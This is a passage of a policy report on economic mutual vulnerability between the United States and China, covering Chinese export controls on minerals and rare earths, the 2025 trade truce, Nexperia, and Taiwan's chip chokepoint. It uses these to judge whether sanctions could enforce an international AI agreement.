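On July 3, 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rules on ASML's machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licenses from August 1. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, and germanium in fiber optics and night-vision equipment. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August, but exports resumed as China issued licenses. In October, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, China announced similar licensing for graphite, the main material in battery anodes.

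These rules applied to every destination, as did the antimony licensing that China added in September 2024. On December 3, 2024, a day after Washington announced more chip controls, China issued a notice aimed at the United States alone. It banned exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. It also banned, "in principle", exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and ordered stricter checks on graphite. Wang and colleagues contrast this open retaliation with the deniable stoppage of 2010.

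The ban did not fully stop the metals from reaching the United States, because China was still selling them to other countries, whose traders could resell them. Thailand and Mexico mine little antimony, but Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from them between December and April, almost as much as in the previous three years combined.

The restrictions made the metals more expensive outside China. In the spring of 2026, gallium cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, according to the IEA. But the restrictions did not cause widespread factory closures, and China won no visible concession. The Netherlands kept its controls on ASML, and the United States continued to add to its own controls.

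### Seven rare earths, April 2025

China's response to President Trump's tariffs in April 2025 did much more damage, although it was not a ban. The Ministry of Commerce required a license for each export of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures, such as those in an electric car's motor.

Exporters could not ship until the ministry had examined their applications, and magnet exports in April 2025 were the lowest in nearly five years, according to SMM's *Rare earth permanent magnets exports in April 2025 hit a record low*. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere ran short of magnets within weeks. Ford stopped making one of its models in Chicago for a week in May.

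Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would add 0.1% to the cost of the car. So a manufacturer would gladly have paid several times the usual price for a magnet, but for some weeks it could not get one.

The ministry eventually granted licenses, and exports recovered. Over the whole year, China exported 57,397 tons of magnets, only 1.3% less than in 2024, according to figures in SMM's *China's Magnet Exports (2022-2026)*. Exports to the United States fell 20%, from 7,446 tons to 5,933.

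The shortage of the controlled elements themselves lasted longer than the totals show. An analyst quoted by S&P Global around the start of 2026 said that exports of some controlled metals and compounds were still below past levels and reached fewer countries. Yttrium oxide, which manufacturers use to coat jet engine parts, sold for about $1,650 a kilogram in North America on November 17, 2026, compared with about $9 in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026).

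The licensing worked better than the ban of December 2024 partly because it covered all destinations. American buyers could not turn to a trader in Thailand, because exports to Thailand needed a license too. Arab oil producers combined their embargo with a general production cut in 1973 for the same reason. China's licensing also harmed European and Japanese carmakers that had no part in the tariff dispute, but the ministry could ease their shortage at any time by approving their applications. The United States agreed to a truce within about six weeks.

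### The package of October 9, 2025

In late September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On October 9, China announced much broader controls. The ministry gave a different reason for them, saying that some foreign buyers had passed controlled rare earths on for military use, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *China expands export control*.

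One notice in the package, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied Chinese export law to goods made in other countries. Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) describes this as a first for China, and Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* traces the idea to the American foreign direct product rule. Under the notice, a foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, parts containing them, and metal "targets" used to coat surfaces in chipmaking. The requirement applied if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value, or if the maker had used Chinese rare earths together with Chinese refining or magnet-making technology.

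Suppose a Japanese company sells a $500 motor to a South Korean maker of chip equipment, and the magnet inside contains dysprosium from China. If the dysprosium is worth 50 cents or more, or at least 0.1% of the motor's price, the Japanese company needs a Chinese license. The comparable American threshold for US parts in foreign goods is usually 25%.

The ministry would normally refuse sales to foreign military users, listed companies and subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. It would decide case by case on items for making logic chips of 14 nanometers or smaller or memory chips with 256 or more layers, and on items for research on AI with potential military uses. Case-by-case review would have let Beijing slow the supply of parts to the AI industry without announcing a ban.

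The notice also addressed a weakness of the 1973 embargo, in which suppliers lost track of their goods after the first sale. It required each seller to give the next buyer a declaration stating how much of the item's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths. Beijing could hardly inspect every motor sold between Japan and South Korea, but a company that lied in its declaration would have risked losing its own supply of magnets.

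Other notices made the April controls harder to avoid. They added five more rare earths, including holmium, which many magnet makers had been adopting to replace the elements already controlled (IEA, *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality*, 2025). They also restricted the machines that a new refinery outside China would need. Further controls covered battery materials and equipment.

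The IEA estimates that the rare earth controls, if fully implemented, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. The figure is the value of the cars, electronics and other goods that depend on the materials. Actual losses would approach that amount only if China refused nearly all licenses and manufacturers found no way around the shortage.

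The ministry's rule on foreign-made goods was due to start on December 1, but China suspended it on November 7, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, so nobody knows how strictly the ministry would have applied it. In return, Washington suspended its own rule on subsidiaries for a year, although China had barely begun to carry out its threat.

### Nexperia

During the same period, China also withheld finished chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple, cheap components that carmakers use by the hundred. It produces most of its silicon wafers in Europe and sends about 70% of its products to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging.

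On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia. It feared that the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended him a few days later. On October 4, China's Ministry of Commerce barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished products.

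Carmakers could not quickly switch to other suppliers, because they have to test and approve each replacement part. Honda halted a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. At the end of October, Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, so each half of the company was withholding what the other needed.

China began to allow exports for civilian use in early November, and on November 19 the Dutch government suspended its order. Beijing had made a European government back down within seven weeks, but its success was only partial. The court's decision was separate from the government's order, so Zhang remained suspended.

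The Netherlands backed down over Nexperia parts that often cost a few cents, even though it had more leverage over the world's chipmakers than almost any other middle power. China's leverage came from its role in packaging the parts and from the time carmakers need to approve new ones. Nexperia does not make AI processors, so the case does not prove that China could stop production of those in the same way.

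### Restrictions on Japan in 2026

In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. She refused China's demand to retract the remark. In January 2026, China tightened its controls on dual-use goods bound for Japan.

This time the trade figures show a large drop. Japan imported 13 tons of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2026, 82% less than a year earlier, and none came from China in four of the six months. Yttrium imports fell by 74%. These figures appear in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026), from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in showing that Japan depends on China. But Global Times took them from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which cited Japan's finance ministry. The figures cover only two rare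 earths, and Japan may have bought more of the same metals in finished magnets.

### Penalties for firms that obey foreign sanctions

China can also punish companies for carrying out another government's sanctions. Under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021, the government can freeze property in China belonging to people and organizations on its countermeasures list, refuse them visas and forbid anyone in China to do business with them. The penalties can extend to executives' families. Regulations issued in March 2025 widened the grounds for penalties to include harm to China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests", according to Pinsent Masons' *China's anti-foreign sanctions regime enters new era of enforcement*.

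A separate "unreliable entity list" restricts foreign firms' trade with China and investment there. China added 67 names to it in 2025, up from three in 2024. Across both lists, about 91% of the cases in 2025 concerned Taiwan, mostly arms sales and military technology. But in February 2025 China also listed an American fashion company and an American biotechnology company, which it accused of discriminating against Chinese firms.

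The law also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who harms them by carrying out foreign sanctions. The first civil case that China's highest court has recognized under the law arose after the United States sanctioned a Chinese company in June 2024 and a foreign customer withheld about 84 million yuan for work already done. A court in Nanjing seized the customer's ship. The customer obtained American permission to put up money for the ship's release, and the Chinese company received everything it was owed. The case ended in mediation, so it did not show what would happen if Washington refused permission.

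The Ministry of Commerce had already issued rules in 2021 against what it considers unjustified use of foreign laws outside their own territory. The State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction in 2026. They address the kind of authority that Washington claims through the foreign direct product rule and that China also claimed in October 2025.

These laws could discourage countries from joining a coalition to sanction a Chinese AI developer. A cloud company in Singapore could lose assets in China if it cut off the developer to comply with the sanctions, or lose access to American chips if it didn't. Firms with little business in China would find it easy to comply, but those with factories there might lobby their governments to stay out of the coalition.

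### What the restrictions cost China

China has lost few sales to its export restrictions so far. In 2025, buyers outside the United States bought about 770 tons more Chinese magnets than the year before, which offset half of the fall in American purchases. China's licensing also lets most ordinary trade continue. If Beijing refused all licenses for a year, it would lose more sales, especially if foreign manufacturers closed and stopped buying other Chinese parts.

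Smuggling and resale weaken the restrictions without costing China much money. Both are hardest to stop for materials such as antimony, which a trader can store, relabel and sell to almost anyone. The ministry's complaint about military buyers suggests that rare earths also got past the restrictions.

The damage to China's standing as a supplier is harder to measure and probably more serious. A manufacturer that lost a month of production in 2025 has reason to pay extra for a supplier elsewhere, and high prices outside China give new refineries a margin they previously lacked. Sprott, an investment firm that sells mining funds, argues that even a much smaller price premium could make Western projects viable. The leading supplier's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*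 (2026). Refineries take years to build, so the 2025 controls can't explain much of that fall.

Beijing has tried to limit the damage by treating some customers better than others. In October 2026, it offered to keep easing rare earth licenses for Europe and said it hoped Europe would help with licenses for Chinese buyers of dual-use goods in return, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). A European government that joined sanctions on China would put those licenses at risk.

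### Which controls apply in December 2026

China has suspended its most far-reaching measures but kept the licensing that closed factories in 2025. The one-year suspensions were due to expire in November 2026. On November 9, China extended the suspension of the October package until January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later, it extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

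| Measure | Applies to | Position on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licenses (2023) | All destinations | In force |
| Graphite licenses (2023) | All destinations | No suspension announced |
| Antimony licenses (2024) | All destinations | In force |
| Ban on dual-use goods for military users (December 2024, first clause) | United States | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter graphite checks (December 2024, second clause) | United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
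| Tungsten licenses (February 2025) | All destinations | In force |
| Licenses for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | All destinations | In force |
| Five more rare earths, processing equipment and battery materials (October 2025) | All destinations | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths or technology (October 2025) | Foreign exporters | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

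The ban on sales to American military users has stayed in place throughout the truce (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). An American arms maker still can't legally buy Chinese gallium for a radar, but a civilian manufacturer can apply for a license.

Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) say the suspension of the mineral ban now ends at about the same time as the trade truce. The rule on foreign-made goods will apply from January 11 if Beijing does nothing, according to Global Trade Alert's *Government announces export controls for foreign entities on rare earths*. China could retaliate against sanctions over AI that winter without passing a new law, either by letting the suspensions expire or by taking longer to process the licenses it already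 requires.

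## Mutual vulnerability between the United States and China

The US suspension of export controls on subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms also expires on January 10, 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). Either government could restart the trade fight by letting its suspension lapse, but it would have to expect the other to do the same.

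Two states are mutually vulnerable when each can do the other serious economic harm. Most trading partners are not mutually vulnerable. If Brazil stopped selling coffee to Germany, German importers would buy from Colombia or Vietnam, and Brazil would look for other customers. Leverage can also be one-sided, like that of the United States over the Netherlands in the dispute over ASML. When two states are mutually vulnerable, a government planning a sanction has to consider how much harm the other state's retaliation would do.

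### Economic mutual assured destruction

During the Cold War, neither superpower could destroy all of the other's missiles in a surprise attack, so an attacker could expect the surviving missiles to destroy its own cities. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction. Natalucci and Rebucci argue that the United States and China have been in an economic version of it since 2025, with American chip technology on one side and Chinese rare earths on the other. By "destruction" they mean economic disruption, and *Mutually Assured Disruption* (Christensen 2023) had already used "disruption" instead.

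Two states of unequal strength can be mutually vulnerable if the weaker one can do more damage than the stronger one will accept, as Iran did in its standoff with the United States over the Strait of Hormuz. Natalucci and Rebucci expect several years of flare-ups that end with both sides backing off and neither winning. They contrast this with a world in which one dominant power coerces everyone else.

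| | If the United States is the only dominant power | If both are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| When Washington escalates | China gives way | China escalates too |
| Chinese retaliation | Symbolic | Does comparable damage |
| How a dispute ends | With Chinese concessions | Both sides suspend their measures but keep the legal powers |
| What companies tell investors | They mention only American restrictions | They mention Chinese restrictions as well |

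Natalucci and Rebucci examined earnings calls, in which executives discuss their results with investors. American technology restrictions dominated mentions of export controls from 2019 to late 2024. Mentions of Chinese rare earth restrictions then began to appear, and by the end of 2025 the gap between the two was less than ten percentage points.

The calls show that executives had begun to worry about China's restrictions, but not how much money those restrictions cost. A passing remark about magnets counts as a mention, and so does a warning that a chip company has lost its Chinese market. Natalucci and Rebucci test the other predictions mainly on the events of 2025, which probably suggested the theory, so the months since their paper came out in August 2026 are a fairer test.

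### From 145% tariffs to the Busan truce

Within days of his inauguration in January 2025, President Trump put a 10% tariff on all Chinese goods. He raised it to 20% in March and added another 34% on April 2, for a total of 54%. China matched that increase and each one that followed. By April 12, the American tariff had reached 145%, and China's tariff on American goods had reached 125%. By then, Trump had paused the new tariffs on every country except China, after American shares, bonds and the dollar fell sharply.

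In Geneva in May, the United States agreed to cut the April tariffs from 125% to 10% for 90 days, which brought the total tariff down to 30%. Within about three weeks, each government had accused the other of breaking the deal. China complained that the United States had restricted AI chips, halted sales of chip-design software and announced that it would revoke Chinese students' visas, according to MLex's *China accuses US of violating trade consensus via multiple sanctions* (2025).

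More talks followed in London and Stockholm. Washington eased the software restrictions, and in August it let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. China continued to require licenses for the seven rare earths, and American manufacturers still had trouble getting supplies. By then, the United States had made most of the concessions on technology.

On September 29 the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which covered subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Firms such as Huawei had been using unlisted subsidiaries to get American technology. China responded to the rule ten days later with its October package, and the two presidents agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule was in effect for only six weeks and that a temporary license exempted many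 deals in allied countries.

### Who gave up what

China made the longer list of promises. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), it agreed to:

- suspend the October controls worldwide
- suspend the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March 4
- suspend or remove other retaliation, including its listing of certain American companies
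- end its investigations of American chip firms
- restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl
- buy at least 25 million metric tons of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

The United States agreed to cut its tariffs by ten percentage points, keep the rest of the April increase on hold, and suspend both the Affiliates Rule and its measures against Chinese shipping for a year.

Apart from the soybeans and the fentanyl chemicals, China was mostly promising to undo its own retaliation. American tariffs, on the other hand, were still 20 points higher than when Trump took office. (The Supreme Court later struck down a core part of them, and the two governments seem to have agreed in May 2026 on how Washington could restore them, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*.)

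The Affiliates Rule is the main reason to think China came out ahead. American governments had treated such export controls as a national security matter and therefore not negotiable. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, argues that China forced Washington to bargain over them by cutting mineral exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* compares China with the European Union, which accepted high American tariffs that year without retaliating. China refused a similar deal and got Washington to roll back tariffs and narrow some planned export restrictions.

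China also delivered less than Washington had announced. The White House said new general licenses would amount to removing every mineral control China had imposed since 2023, but China still requires licenses for seven rare earths.

Each country had shown that it could hurt the other, as Natalucci and Rebucci's theory requires. But in the truce, the United States gave up a security measure it had wanted to keep, while China mainly gave up measures it had adopted to bargain with.

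### Sanctions that Washington considered and dropped

Hackers linked to China spent years inside the networks of American telephone companies, in a spying campaign known as Salt Typhoon. They also broke into a state's Army National Guard network. Washington planned to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency, but halted the plan to protect the trade truce, according to a December 2025 Financial Times report described in NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). The report also said Washington would not impose major new export controls on China. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) concludes that the administration cared less about striking back at Chinese hackers than about managing trade with Beijing.

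Sanctions on a spy agency would probably have cost American companies very little, since few of them do business with one. Washington held back because of how China might respond. A small sanction can therefore be as hard to impose as a large one if the target might end a truce over either.

Before a presidential summit planned for April 2026, the administration also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on Chinese equipment for American data centers, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. It put off proposed bans on TP-Link's routers and on Chinese electric trucks and buses as well. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of government agencies had approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other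 companies to the Commerce Department's blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

In July 2026, senior American officials called for investigations of Chinese AI companies over distillation (training a model on a more capable model's answers). Sanctions might follow, according to reports. China's commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused material harm, and said that American companies distilled Chinese models too (Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026)). According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Washington had not blacklisted any developer of Chinese open models over distillation by mid-October.

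Fear of retaliation may not fully explain this case. The Chinese ministry noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese models. American developers also found their own remedy, as safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder and helped delay the Chinese company Z.AI's next flagship model, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

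Canada's experience suggests that willingness to retaliate is not enough to deter American trade pressure. Only China and Canada answered Trump's 2025 tariffs with tariffs of their own, according to AP's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026). But Canada has no equivalent of China's hold on rare earths, and in September 2026 Trump announced 50% tariffs on some Canadian goods and a ban on others while giving President Xi Jinping a red-carpet welcome in Washington. Jeff Moon, a former American trade official, told AP that Trump picks on weaker countries when he can and stops when he can't.

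### A truce with room for new restrictions

Smaller disputes continued despite the truce. In August 2026, China responded to new measures from two American agencies by tightening controls on drone parts bound for the United States and penalizing several American organizations. Its commerce ministry called the response "generally restrained" (Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026)).

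At the September summit, the two governments agreed to extend the truce, cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and start the AI dialogue and the incident channel (Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026)). The tariff cuts cover American farm products, wood and cosmetics, and Chinese toys, decorations and small appliances (AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026)), none of which is strategic.

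On November 16, Washington issued its rule on the remote use of AI chips. Trump left the same day for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), he suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions on a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. BIS, which is part of Lutnick's department, said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule.

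The rule could seriously damage Chinese AI companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Z.AI had hoped to release its flagship by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay the release until 2027.

China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). But about a week after the rule came out, China extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to the United States. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology (EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026)), though the truce survived.

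So Washington can still restrict Chinese AI directly, at least when it presents the restriction as closing a gap in existing controls. This fits Natalucci and Rebucci's theory, since they expect lower-level competition to continue. But the theory rules out little, because it is consistent both with Washington backing down over Salt Typhoon and with Washington going ahead with the chip rule. A much better test would be a full cutoff of rare earths or chip technology, which neither government has tried.

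| American measure | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Tariffs added in 2025 | Partly struck down by the Supreme Court; truce runs to January 10, 2027 |
| Affiliates Rule | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Measures against Chinese shipping | Suspension extended in November 2026 |
| Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Allowed under license |
| Sanctions on the Ministry of State Security | Plan halted by December 2025 |
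| Blacklisting of DeepSeek, CXMT and 100 others | Approved by officials; on hold in June 2026 |
| Blacklisting over distillation | None by mid-October 2026 |
| Rule on remote use of AI chips | In force since November 19, 2026 |

*China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that China extended its own suspensions of tariffs, port fees and penalties on 27 American organizations in the same month.

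### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Governments can use economic weapons, watch the damage and stop. A rare earth cutoff takes weeks to close a factory, and the factory can reopen when shipments resume, whereas a nuclear war could kill most of a country's people in an afternoon. The United States and China both used economic weapons and then stopped in 2025, which makes their economic threats easier to believe than nuclear threats, but also easier to defy.

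Stockpiles further weaken the comparison with nuclear vulnerability, because no store of supplies would help a city under nuclear attack as much as it can help a manufacturer in a short trade dispute. A carmaker with six months of magnets could keep producing through a four-month dispute over a training run, though the same stock would be little help in a five-year break.

Economic deterrence is in one respect safer than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power may fear losing its missiles if it waits for the other side to strike. American chip controls leave China's refineries intact, so Beijing can wait a few weeks to respond without losing its ability to retaliate. Over several years, however, either government may prefer to use its leverage before it shrinks, because both countries are working to end their dependence on each other.

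Natalucci and Rebucci also see mutual vulnerability in finance, where Washington can cut China off from dollar payments and Beijing can retaliate through its holdings of American government debt and its power over American businesses in China. CFR doubts that finance gives either country that much leverage. China used its minerals rather than its bond holdings to retaliate against the tariffs. It can also fund its industrial plans from its own savings, and Russia kept fighting in Ukraine after the G7 froze its reserves. Financial sanctions by a coalition could therefore fail to stop a Chinese AI program.

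Nuclear strategists also noticed that two countries too frightened for all-out war might feel free to fight smaller wars. In *The Long Peace That Isn't*, the blogger guywj sees the same pattern in trade, where disputes between the two larger powers harm middle powers, especially in Europe. China's licensing of magnet exports harmed European carmakers in this way in 2025.

### What this means for an AI agreement

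Mutual vulnerability could protect either country if it broke an AI agreement. The United States blamed hackers linked to China for Salt Typhoon, a serious attack on American networks, and had sanctions ready, but it chose to keep the truce. China might therefore expect to escape sanctions for a violation. The United States could be equally confident about its own violations, because if China responded by cutting off rare earths, Washington could tighten its chip controls in return. Beijing might then decide that the penalty was not worth the fight.

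But sanctions could not undo the spying that had already happened. A forbidden training run might still be under way, so the other government would have more to gain by acting.

On the opposite reading, mutual vulnerability could give both governments a reason to comply with an AI agreement, provided they expected a serious breach to end the truce. If the truce collapsed, China would face higher tariffs and the Affiliates Rule, and American factories could run short of magnets again. Neither government would need new sanctions to respond to a breach, because each could let its suspensions lapse.

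The dispute after the Geneva trade deal offers some evidence that mutual vulnerability can sustain an agreement. China accused Washington of breaking the deal while American manufacturers were short of rare earths, and Washington later eased its restrictions on chip-design software. No court could settle who was in breach, but pressure from both sides kept the deal in place. A hidden AI training run would be harder to police because the violation might stay secret for months, whereas Chinese engineers knew at once when the software sales stopped.

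Both governments already use the suspended measures as leverage over tariffs, soybeans and fentanyl. If a trade dispute brought the Affiliates Rule back into force in January, Washington could no longer threaten to revive it over AI. Negotiators could reserve certain measures for AI violations, but each government would have to give up using them in trade talks.

Even then, the threat to end the truce would be credible only against a large and obvious breach. Few governments would risk closing car factories because the other side had delayed inspectors for a month or left a few thousand chips off a declaration. A patient violator could use many small breaches to prepare a large training run.

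A very large breach poses the opposite problem, because the violator may value the model more than the truce. Natalucci and Rebucci warn that a technological surprise could upset the balance between the two countries. If a government expected the forbidden model to speed up its work on chips or mineral processing, it might see the violation as a way to end its vulnerability.

On the evidence so far, mutual vulnerability is more likely to protect a violator than to restrain one. The United States has repeatedly given up penalties to keep the truce, and neither government has yet had to choose between the truce and an AI program it badly wanted.

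## Taiwan: can the main maker of leading-edge chips be sanctioned?

China has escaped several American penalties because it could retaliate. Taiwan's chips are at least as hard to replace as China's refined rare earths, but controlling that chokepoint isn't enough to keep Taiwan safe from sanctions, because it relies on the United States for chipmaking tools, weapons and protection from China.

### The silicon shield

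Some people in Taiwan already see the chip industry as protection, though against invasion rather than sanctions. They call it the silicon shield, a phrase coined by the journalist Craig Addison. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, Addison (2000) argued that the island's factories deterred China from attacking. Taiwan was then the third-largest producer of computer hardware, and a war would have cut off American companies such as IBM and Dell from their suppliers. He argued that this dependence made it "highly probable" that the United States would defend Taiwan. He drew a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he thought the American-led coalition cared more about Kuwait's oil than about Kuwait.

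Either claim could be true without the other. China might fear the economic damage even if Washington did not intend to fight, or Washington might feel bound to fight and China might attack anyway.

In 2022, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued that harm to China's own economy was one reason for it not to invade Taiwan. He said an invasion would make the company's factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides, according to the Taipei Times (2022). China also could not count on capturing a working industry because, according to another Taipei Times (2022) article, factories that survived the fighting would almost certainly lose the foreign suppliers they need.

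American export controls have since reduced what China would lose in a war. According to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026), the controls stop TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies, which now rely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC is one or two generations behind, but a war would hurt these companies less because they have already lost TSMC as a supplier of leading-edge chips.

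The other objection is political. Bloomberg Economics notes that President Xi treats unification as central to the Communist Party's legitimacy and regards past reliance on economic incentives as a failure. It thinks Beijing is holding back for now because an invasion might fail and because China has other ways to put pressure on Taiwan, and neither reason depends on chips.

A Taipei Times (2025) column calls the silicon shield a myth because the United States wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist control decades before the island made advanced chips. That shows the United States had other motives for helping Taiwan, though chips could still have added to them.

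Recent events fit Addison's argument less well. The US trade deficit with Taiwan rose from $73.7 billion in 2024 to $126.9 billion in the first 11 months of 2025, largely because of AI chips, according to Reuters' *US, Taiwan finalise deal to cut tariffs, boost purchases of US goods*. American promises to Taiwan did not grow stronger. At a defense conference in 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth said the United States would "fight and win" if deterrence failed. At the same conference a year later, he did not mention Taiwan on stage, and when asked about a proposed $14 billion arms sale to the island, he said the decision was the president's (Dobell 2026, *What a Taiwan war would mean*). One speech, given soon after a friendly summit in Beijing, is thin evidence, but greater dependence evidently does not guarantee a firmer commitment.

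### What a breach by Taiwan would look like

Taiwan trains few frontier models, so it would be more likely to break an AI agreement by supplying chips for someone else's forbidden training run than by running its own. If the agreement required chipmakers to register every AI processor and sell only to approved buyers, Taiwan's government could break it by letting TSMC leave 50,000 processors off the register or by keeping inspectors out of a factory.

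Taiwan might not be a party to the agreement. Most governments do not recognize it as a state, and China would object to its signing. It would probably have to accept the rules through a side arrangement, as it does in trade. USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* explains that the United States and Taiwan reached their 2026 trade deal through unofficial representative offices.

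### How much the rest of the world needs Taiwan

Bloomberg puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%, based on production capacity in 2024. Some other estimates are much higher. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* (2024) gives 92% for chips of 10 nanometers and smaller, and *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) gives 90–92% for capacity below 10 nanometers.

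Suppose a country imports all its advanced chips and gets the same share of them from Taiwan as the world does. By the formula from the section on chokepoints, with an elasticity of 1, losing 62% of its supply would multiply the cost by 2.6, and losing 92% would multiply it by 12.5. The higher figure is probably the better guide for AI processors, since TSMC makes almost all the leading ones.

In the figures Bloomberg used, TSMC also took 70% of the revenue of the world's foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. Its share later reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026). Even if Samsung and SMIC had spare factories of the right kind, they could replace only a small part of TSMC's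 output.

### How much Taiwan needs the rest of the world

Almost everything inside a Taiwanese chip factory comes from abroad. Of the six long-time machine suppliers TSMC names, three are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA), two are Dutch (ASML and ASM) and one is Japanese (Tokyo Electron). Taiwan also needs Japanese wafers and chemicals and imports nearly all its fuel, so its factories depend on regular shipping.

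In September 2026, Taiwan's cabinet described a program to develop its own chip-design software, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan steps up chip R&D, homegrown design software* (2026). Taiwan is unlikely to replace the American software soon, since even China, with far more money to spend, is probably years from doing so.

The largest dependence is military. Bloomberg thinks China would probably overwhelm Taiwan's defenses quickly if the United States stayed out.

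Washington has already used this position to get promises from Taiwan about chips. In the US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, Taiwan agreed to align its export controls with the American foreign direct product rule and to make no agreements with China on technologies such as AI (Global Taiwan Institute, *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, 2026). Taiwan's economics ministry was planning the new export rules in November (Chuang, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, 2026).

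In return, the United States set its tariff on most Taiwanese goods at 15% or the normal rate, whichever is higher, and promised favorable treatment under any chip tariffs. The extent of that treatment depends partly on Taiwan's "economic and national security alignment", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Taiwan trade agreement includes tariff cuts*. Washington could therefore penalize a breach by making the treatment less favorable, without a new sanctions law.

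### What each sanction would stop

The table sets out the likely effects of the main options, judging by where each good enters production.

| Sanction on Taiwan | What it would stop | Who would suffer first |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on buying Taiwanese chips | Sales of AI processors and phones | Nvidia, Apple and other customers in the sender's country |
| Tariff on Taiwanese chips | Little at first, because buyers have few alternatives | The same customers |
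| Ban on selling new machines | New factories and newer processes | The machine makers, and TSMC's customers later |
| Ban on spare parts and servicing | Existing production, as machines break down | TSMC, then its customers |
| Ban on design software | New chip designs | Taiwanese designers such as MediaTek |
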